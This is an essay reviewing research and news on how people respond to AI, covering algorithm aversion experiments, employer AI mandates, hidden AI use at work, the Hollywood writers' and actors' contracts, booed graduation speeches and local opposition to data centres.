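Some professionals ignore statistical advice that would improve their decisions. In a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% used algorithms when making clinical predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its answers.

Participants predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more money for more accurate predictions. They could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how far participants who chose the model could alter its predictions. The first experiment had 288 participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 online.

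| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | None | 32 |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73 |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76 |
| Online | None | 47 |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71 |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71 |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68 |

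In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people who could move a model's forecast by only two percentiles were about as willing to use the model as those who could move it by ten. People who could adjust the forecast also made more accurate predictions than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again.

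People do not always start out distrusting algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, so professionals may be harder to persuade than the participants in most experiments.

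The forecasting experiments involved students and online workers who had a few dollars at stake. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic system risks harming a patient and having to defend the decision, which might make control less attractive. The two-percentile result is also uncomfortable, because so small an adjustment won people over even though it can't correct a serious error. The participants at least knew how little control they had, whereas an employer that says a human makes every final decision, but allows ten seconds for each, offers much less control than it appears to.

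### Making people use it

Some employers require employees to use AI whether or not they are convinced of its value. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's order to double software developers' output with AI, mentions that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. According to the same study, such mandates rely on industry leaders' public promises of large gains, although credible evidence supports far more modest ones.

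Requiring employees to use AI can get them to start. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a firm that gave its staff an AI assistant on 1 March 2025, but few used it voluntarily. On 31 March the firm began requiring 200 queries from each covered non-production employee, and the number of first-time users rose sharply. The rule applied to all branches at once, so there was no comparison group, but the timing suggests that the rule probably caused the increase.

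The researchers interpret first use as experimentation, which doesn't necessarily mean employees made the assistant part of their regular work. A quota of queries is a particularly poor measure of regular use, because an employee can meet it with queries unrelated to work, such as asking about the weather. UTAUT would predict the surge, since pressure matters most when people have little experience. It would also predict that people who found the assistant useless would stop using it once nobody was counting their queries.

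Experience with an AI tool can raise acceptance without an order to use it. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) examined Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one organization, drawing its sample from 550 employees with licences. Scientific staff were fairly reserved at first but became markedly more positive about its effect on their productivity and workload. Administrative staff started out positive and changed less. The researchers think the change came from people learning which tasks Copilot was good for, rather than from improvements to Copilot. They recommend training for specific kinds of work, which seems sensible, but showing that training raised use would require comparing trained and untrained staff. The sample was also not representative, and people who had given up on Copilot may have been less inclined to answer.

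*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a field experiment in which companies gave some workers Copilot but did not require them to use it for particular tasks. It lists curiosity about a new tool and introductory training sessions among the possible influences on early use. An experiment that also required some workers to use Copilot could show how much requiring use increases it, and whether the increase lasts.

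*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a finding that software developers who made frequent use of AI for programming had more trust in it than other developers did, but also saw it as more of a danger to their jobs. If use leads to acceptance, developers should show it most clearly, since more than 70% of them reported using AI every day in 2026. The finding is a correlation, but it makes sense, because people who know a tool well can see which parts of their job it could replace. Companies that expect familiarity to reassure their developers may find that it makes them more worried.

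Developers' enthusiasm is also an unreliable sign that a tool helps. In one study that *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites, experienced open-source developers believed AI had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer with it. They used early-2025 tools, and today's are far better, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about current tools. The developers' mistaken impression still matters to employers who judge an AI mandate by asking staff whether they feel more productive.

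### Hiding AI use, and hiding its failures

Other people's opinions can also discourage professionals from using AI. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an online platform received recommendations from an AI. Those who knew that an evaluator could see how much they relied on it used it less and performed worse. Telling them that the evaluator already knew about their good record did not remove their fear of being judged. They may have been right to worry, because when workers evaluated other people, they penalized three extra uses of the AI's recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer.

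Outside experiments, many workers hide their use of AI. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes an early-years educator who deleted the dashes from AI-written observations of children because they were "super obvious" signs of AI. Another worker's team hid its AI use completely from management. People were often more open with colleagues, who could usually recognize AI-generated work anyway. One worker reported that "they all want me to use AI", as long as detection software could not identify the writing.

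According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers have a particularly strong reason to stay quiet about using AI because their future work depends on clients' reviews. The paper also cites evidence that people judge novices more harshly than established professionals for work that seems to come from AI. Experienced consultants may be able to present their use of the same tool as a sign of efficiency.

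Secrecy prevents colleagues from learning from each other. People interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) removed signs of AI from their work to avoid stigma, and one colleague had to see others' screens to learn that they used AI. Where enthusiasm for AI is the norm, people may hide its failures instead. A lecturer quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) preferred to keep quiet about a failed attempt to use AI because some colleagues loved it and "won't hear anything bad against it."

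These studies show that people hide both their use of AI and its failures, but they don't show how common either kind of concealment is. A manager could easily overestimate opposition to AI if staff conceal their use of it, or overestimate the tool's success if they conceal its failures. Dismissing criticism makes failures more likely to stay hidden, because people who notice that a tool doesn't work have less reason to report it. This is close to the rubber-stamped consent that Follett warned about.

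### Quality, judgement, liability and pay

Professionals object to AI for different reasons, and an employer that solves one problem may leave the others untouched.

| Objection | Example | What might answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | Doctors think that prescribing software endangers patients | Repairing or withdrawing the software |
| Professional judgement | A developer must approve an AI agent's changes without time to understand them | Time to check the work and the authority to reject it |
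| Liability | A script written by AI leaves the studio unable to claim copyright | Rules on who may use AI and who is responsible for the result |
| Pay | A screenwriter gets a lower fee for rewriting an AI's draft than for writing an original script | A guaranteed full fee |

The objection about judgement becomes more pressing as AI takes on longer tasks. Developers used to check single suggestions. Those who supervise AI agents may have to follow changes across many files, decide when to step in and respond to requests for approval, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Someone who spends the day approving a machine's work may reasonably feel that this isn't the job they trained for, even if the work is good.

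Improving the software addresses objections about its quality but can make objections about pay more urgent. Studios have little reason to replace a screenwriter with a program that writes badly, so a company that responds to worried writers by showing how well its new model writes gives them more reason to worry.

### The Hollywood writers' strike

American film and television writers went on strike on 2 May 2023, partly over AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), had been negotiating a new contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios. The guild wanted to prohibit AI from writing or rewriting scripts, stop companies from using AI output as source material, and keep writers' work out of AI training. According to WGA (2023), a summary of both sides' positions on 1 May, the studios rejected these proposals and offered annual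 meetings "to discuss advancements in technology".

The strike would probably have happened without AI, because the two sides also disagreed about pay, the number of writers on each show and payments from streaming. The guild estimated that its proposals would bring writers about $429 million a year and the studios' offer about $86 million.

The studios did not call the writers ignorant or afraid, but their reply of 4 May committed them only to more talks. In it, AMPTP (2023) agreed that AI raised "hard, important creative and legal questions" that needed much more discussion. It added that writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how they received credit, and that the existing contract already allowed only a person to count as a writer. In August the studios went a little further, promising that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, but the guild rejected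 that offer as well, as ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023) reports.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) strike lasted 148 days, one of the longest stoppages in Hollywood's history (Los Angeles Times, *WGA members easily ratify new contract to end 148-day strike*, 2023). Members then approved the contract by 8,435 votes to 90 (WGA, *2023 MBA Ratified*, 2023). *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the contract's article on AI.

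| Situation | Under the 2023 contract |
| --- | --- |
| A writer wants to use AI | Allowed if the company consents and the writer follows its policies |
| A company wants a writer to use AI to write | The company may not require it |
| A company wants a writer to use software that detects plagiarism | The company may require it |
| A company gives a writer AI-generated material | Allowed, but the company must say so, and it cannot reduce the writer's pay or credit |
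| A company wants to train AI on scripts | Unsettled, with the guild free to argue that the contract or the law forbids it |

In the contract's worked example, a company gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite. The company must pay at least the minimum for an original screenplay, plus an additional sum due when a writer starts without assigned material, and the AI draft does not count towards the credits. If the company later hires a second writer to revise the result, it can pay that writer the ordinary rewriting fee, because there is now a draft by a human writer. Studios can still generate as many AI drafts as they like, but they can't use them to pay the first writer less.

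The guild's summary says that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", which makes the contract sound stricter than it is. The contract's article on AI says only that AI output does not count as literary material, and then sets out what happens when a company uses it. The writers first sought something close to a ban, but settled for rules on consent, disclosure, credit and pay. The studios also strengthened their original offer to meet the guild, agreeing to do so at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

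The strike is therefore a good example of people resisting the conditions under which they would have to work with a technology rather than trying to abolish it. Writers could accept AI under some conditions and still dislike it. In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, a supporter of the terms said, "Every writer I know loathes it", while explaining that the contract left room for future uses such as research. The guild's magazine, Written By, has since described AI models as "built on the mass theft of writers' work". A union can negotiate over fees more easily than over whether a technology should exist, so the writers may have wanted more than they could win in the contract.

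### What later bargaining changed

The next negotiation was much calmer. PBS's *Screenwriters union reaches four-year tentative agreement with Hollywood studios* reports that the two sides agreed after about three weeks. Union members approved the contract in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026).

The new Writers Guild of America contract keeps all the 2023 terms on AI. It adds that a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The guild's summary lists no right to refuse the licence and no guaranteed payment to writers. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

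Writers who regard training AI on their work as theft might have fought harder over it, but their health fund was in trouble, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA) made the fund a key focus of the talks. The guild won a projected $280 million in new contributions from the companies. This suggests that many writers were willing to set aside a moral objection to AI, at least for a while, to protect something more urgent. They had not necessarily given it up. In October 2026 the guild supported The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On the same page, the guild tells members to refuse AI transcription when they pitch an idea, because a transcript, however accurate, would amount to written work the company had not paid for.

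The film and television actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was concerned about "synthetic performers", which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines as performers made entirely by generative AI and not copied from a particular person. The union's 2026 contract lets producers use them only if they bring "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Of the members who voted, 91.4% approved the contract, but only 19.3% of eligible members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what most actors think of the terms.

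The union expects the rule to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, partly because the union can take disputes to arbitration. The rule's effect will depend largely on what arbitrators accept as "value". A studio could argue that a synthetic performer adds a lot of value because it never ages or gets injured.

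## Graduation speeches and data centres: two cases of open opposition

Hollywood's writers could bargain over AI because the studios needed their scripts. Most people who dislike AI have nothing comparable to withhold. In May 2026, American students booed graduation speakers who praised AI, but booing could not stop anyone from building it. Residents who opposed data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models, had more power because a data centre needs land and permits.

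### What the speakers said

Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, addressed arts, humanities and communication graduates at the University of Central Florida on 8 May. 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’* reports that she remarked that change can be daunting, then said, "The rise of artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution." The crowd murmured and then booed, and someone shouted "AI SUCKS!" According to Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, the graduates cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives a few years earlier, and jeered again when she said it was now in the palm of their hands.

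The next day, at Middle Tennessee State University, students booed the record executive Scott Borchetta for saying that AI was "rewriting production as we sit here". He replied, "Deal with it," and then told them to make the tool work for them, as NPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) reports.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke to about 10,000 University of Arizona graduates on 15 May. Android Central's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt booed after AI remarks* reports that the crowd reacted loudly as soon as he mentioned that *Time* magazine had honoured the "architects" of AI. The crowd booed more when he said that AI would "touch every profession, every classroom, every hospital". The booing rose again when he described AI's influence as inevitable: "The question is not whether AI will shape the world. It will." Schmidt then said the real question was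 whether the graduates would help to shape AI.

| Speaker and university | Message about AI | Response | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caulfield, Central Florida | It is the next industrial revolution | Boos | Many graduates were heading for creative work |
| Borchetta, Middle Tennessee State | It is changing music production, so use it | Boos | "Deal with it" came after the booing began |
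| Schmidt, Arizona | It will shape the world, and graduates can help to shape it | Boos | Students had planned a protest about his record |
| Chris Duffey, Marquette | People must decide what to do with innovation | Boos | Students had petitioned for a different speaker |
| Sundar Pichai, Stanford | Almost none | A walkout | The protest was about Google's government work |
| Ronny Chieng, Harvard | Graduates should destroy it | Applause | He is a comedian |

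### What the graduates objected to

The inevitability claim cannot explain most of the booing. Schmidt's audience started booing before he made it. Duffey, who promotes AI for the software company Adobe, told Marquette's graduates that "only you can decide what should be done", which is close to the opposite of technological determinism, but students booed him too.

Schmidt also acknowledged the graduates' concerns, telling them that he could hear them and calling their fears about jobs and machines "rational". One graduate, Olivia Malone, still called the speech "the longest Gemini ad ever", referring to Google's chatbot. She objected to a speaker with something to sell, so a better-worded acknowledgement might not have helped.

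The Arizona speech is a poor test of how students respond to arguments about AI, because it is unclear how much of the booing was about AI. University Herald's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026) describes flyers, circulated before Schmidt spoke, that urged people to boo or turn their backs. The organizers objected to his support for large AI projects and to a lawsuit in which a former partner accused him of sexual assault and harassment, which he denies. More than 1,200 people had signed a petition to remove him as speaker. Caulfield's speech is better evidence, because the reports mention no planned protest and the booing followed a sentence about AI.

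Pichai, who runs Google, mostly avoided the subject of AI at Stanford on 14 June, apart from joking that his surname ends in "AI". According to The Stanford Daily's *Google CEO addresses graduates amid student walkout* (2026), between 100 and 200 of about 6,000 graduates walked out over Google's involvement with the Israeli government and US immigration enforcement. Stanford graduates had also walked out in each of the previous two years, so some might have left whoever was speaking. The investor Vinod Khosla dismissed the protesters as "biased, idiotic, shortsighted" (Lichtenberg, 2026), but the protest was not mainly about AI.

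Chieng's reception at Harvard shows that graduates were willing to hear about AI at their ceremonies. They applauded loudly when he told them that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI", according to *Ronny Chieng says what everyone's thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026). Chieng is a comedian and was exaggerating, so the applause does not mean that they want AI abolished. But he also made a serious objection that better software would not address, which is that using AI for creative work takes away the part people enjoy.

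The simplest explanation for the booing is that many graduates expected AI to hurt them and resented hearing it praised on a day meant to celebrate them. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in a dozen years. Sami Wargo, who booed Duffey, had applied for about 30 jobs without success. Many of the advertisements asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of Wargo's classes had banned it. Malone also complained that universities penalized students for using AI and then invited a speaker who promoted it. Others told NPR they were worried about the environment, harm to minority communities and billionaires getting richer.

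Brown (2026), a university president, puts more of the blame on universities in *The changing narrative of higher education in an AI era*. Brown argues that universities have sold degrees as a route to higher pay, so graduates feel cheated when a speaker suggests that AI has changed that bargain. This account is compatible with fear about jobs and may explain why the anger was so strong at a graduation.

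All of this evidence comes from clips and interviews. Nobody counted the people booing, and a few hundred can sound like a whole stadium. The Florida clip spread quickly, and students at later ceremonies may have copied the students in it. Speakers who praised AI to polite applause did not make the news, so these cases cannot show how often graduates object.

### Why polls on data centres differ

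Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area and 27% were in favour. At almost the same time, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* put opposition at only 49%. The main difference is that Annenberg's respondents could give a neutral answer, which 30% did, whereas Gallup offered only degrees of support and opposition. The last column of the table excludes people who took neither side.

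| Poll | Oppose (%) | Support (%) | Opposed, among those who took a side (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 26 | 51 | 34 |
| Heatmap, September 2025 | 42 | 44 | 49 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | 71 | 27 | 72 |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 65 | 25–26 | 72 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 61 | 14 | 81 |

When neutral answers are excluded, the three polls from spring 2026 almost agree. Gallup's question also said the data centre would support AI, but the close match suggests this made little difference. It is still misleading to say that seven in ten Americans firmly oppose a local data centre, because many of them would choose a neutral answer if offered one.

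Distance matters too, because "in your area" could mean the next street or the next county. Alberto's compilation *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, the source of the Change Research figures, also reports about 74% opposition to a data centre near respondents' own homes.

Question wording cannot explain the trend, however. Opposition rose by 12 points in four months in Annenberg's polling, and by 39 points in about a year in Change Research's. In Virginia, which has more experience of data centres than most states, the share of voters comfortable with one nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026.

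### Moratoria, cancellations and votes

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide temporary ban on large new data centres. The order pauses state environmental permits for one year, while the state writes new rules, for any data centre that can use 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. According to the law firm Linklaters, developers had already asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid. The state had almost none in operation (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*), so the order mostly affects planned data centres. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Oregon took the milder step of suspending tax breaks for data centres for a year (Axios, *The AI backlash is growing in Oregon and beyond*).

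Developers are also abandoning more projects. According to counts by the publication Heatmap, cited in Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), local opposition led to two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. More than 20 followed in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Another tracker gives much larger numbers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the same three months. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so these totals don't show how many were stopped for good. Developers can sometimes continue even after a project is rejected. Tucson's council voted 7–0 against a data centre linked to Amazon in August 2025, and the developer then got zoning approval from the county. In Saline, Michigan, construction began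 on a $16 billion data centre a few weeks after residents voted against it.

The cancellations are also small compared with what the industry plans to build, and opposition has not yet stopped the wider expansion. The 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, while one forecast puts American data centres' total demand at 106 gigawatts by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

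In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first referendum to restrict data centres, by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and chose to limit data centres in 40 of them (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). That brought the year's total to 46 out of 47.

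These places are not typical of the country. Most of the measures reached the ballot through residents' petitions, so the votes took place where opponents had already organized. Some measures were only advisory, and supporters of a proposed statewide ban in Ohio did not collect enough signatures. Still, opponents hardly ever lost these votes, even though opponents who organize a petition often lose the vote that follows.

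Cities have continued to act since the election. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until the end of June 2027. Congress is less likely to support a ban. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) examined the positions of 393 winning candidates and found that 62% supported regulation or conditional development and 16% supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government.

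### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, was the only place to vote in the industry's favour in November. It had also been through an angry dispute, which Rogelberg (2026) describes in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*.

In July 2025 the mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with Applied Digital, a Dallas developer. The public learned of the company's proposed $3 billion data centre on 18 August. A week later, at the first public meeting, residents asked about noise, water, jobs, electricity bills and how such a large project would change the town (Dubensky, 2025, *Data Center Proposed for Harwood Prompts Anger*). The company promised 200 to 300 jobs and said the data centre would not raise electricity rates or use much water.

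At the hearing on 2 September, Mayor Blake Hankey interrupted a resident who wanted to criticize how the company had approached the city, and tried to limit comments to the zoning change. Route Fifty's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025) reports that Hankey and others later talked about the company themselves. Officials had three opponents removed, according to KFGO's *Harwood Mayor Blake Hankey speaks during public hearing on data center*, and the council unanimously gave its first approval.

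People expected the final vote in October, but the council approved the rezoning at a special meeting on 10 September, 23 days after the project became public. The hall was full, and opponents pressed signs against the windows. Harwood residents had little time to influence the decision, though Applied Digital says it holds many more meetings than the law requires.

Hankey's main arguments were about Harwood rather than AI. He said the data centre would shield the town from Fargo's growth, and accused Fargo of trying to annex the site for its tax revenue (ENR). Applied Digital later agreed to pay for the substation and power line it needed, as part of $75 million in upgrades to the region's power system, according to Minot Daily News' *Data center developer invests east, looks west* (2026).

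By January 2026, opponents had formed a group and drafted an amendment to the town's charter that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. In November, 325 of the 430 people who voted rejected it.

The vote shows that a high-handed approval process does not always produce a majority for new restrictions a year later. It does not show that residents came round to the data centre or that secrecy works. Construction had started more than a year earlier, so the amendment would mainly have affected later projects and perhaps the data centre's expansion. Some voters may have disliked the data centre and still not wanted to make it harder to build other things, and rationalization might have played a part too. Many of the angriest people lived outside the town and could not vote on its charter.

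### A town with a reason to say yes

Applied Digital had an easier time in Ellendale, a North Dakota town of about 1,100 where it built an earlier data centre. The mayor, Don Flaherty, had watched the population shrink and welcomed the company. In KVRR's *Harwood Looks at Ellendale as Example of Applied Digital AI Data Center*, he says its facilities have reversed the decline. According to the North Dakota Governor's Office, a related housing project was being built while the data centre expanded.

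The same company offered jobs in both places, but Ellendale had a problem that new jobs and houses might solve. Harwood was already growing, and many of its residents doubted they would gain anything. This fits Fischhoff's point about giving people a good deal, since new jobs were worth more to Ellendale than to Harwood.

Ellendale, however, is only a partial example of consent. Some residents objected there too, and the most favourable accounts come from the mayor and the governor, who both supported the project. Officials consented, which is not the same as residents voting before construction.

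### Electricity, water and noise

People might oppose data centres for the same reasons they oppose any large industrial site, whatever executives say about AI. The reasons opponents gave Gallup support this explanation. Half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, about a fifth each mentioned quality of life and economic costs such as higher bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. Supporters' reasons were just as practical, with 55% mentioning jobs.

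The timing also supports this explanation. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between spring and summer 2026, while views of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Among people who used AI many times a month or almost every day, 29% expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who never used it. Yet 60% of these heavy users opposed a local data centre, close to the 64% of non-users. If these correlations are a good guide, a company could persuade people that AI is useful and good for America without making them more willing to live near a data centre.

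Some evidence points the other way. Only 53% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose a nuclear power station in their area, so data centres are considerably less popular than nuclear plants, which have a worse reputation for danger. The difference may still be about electricity, which power stations supply and data centres consume. Annenberg also found the most opposition to data centres among adults under 30 (70%), who have become especially negative about AI, but Gallup found no meaningful difference by age.

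Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of Wisconsin voters who thought that data centres' costs exceeded their benefits rose from 56% to 85% among Democrats, but only from 53% to 55% among Republicans. Bills and noise do not easily explain this difference, since supporters of both parties pay for electricity. Democrats may have started to associate data centres with technology companies or with President Trump, who backed the one in Port Washington.

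Hearings can also make opposition look more technical than it is. A zoning board has to consider traffic, noise and land use, so people who object to AI itself have a reason to talk about noise, as Hankey's attempt to limit comments suggests. But Gallup's open question had no such restriction, and relatively few people mentioned AI. A researcher could test how much the AI label matters by describing the same building, with the same power and water demand, to some residents as an AI data centre and to others as storage for medical records.

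For now, local effects seem to be the main cause of opposition to data centres, though attitudes to AI probably contribute. Many residents also object to how officials made the decision, a concern that is neither technical nor about AI. Michael Beaster, who campaigned for the Port Washington referendum, said that the city's existing project had not had enough public input. According to the Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide*, he was "not saying that they can't happen" but wanted residents to have a voice in future projects.

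AI companies, including OpenAI, responded to the November votes by rebranding their building plans and promising benefits to communities. A new name is unlikely to satisfy people worried about their electricity bills, but it might help if the companies paid for grid upgrades. People also have to believe the benefits exist. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres help pay for schools and keep property taxes down, yet 51% of voters thought the data centres were making their tax bills worse. Better information might correct this factual mistake.
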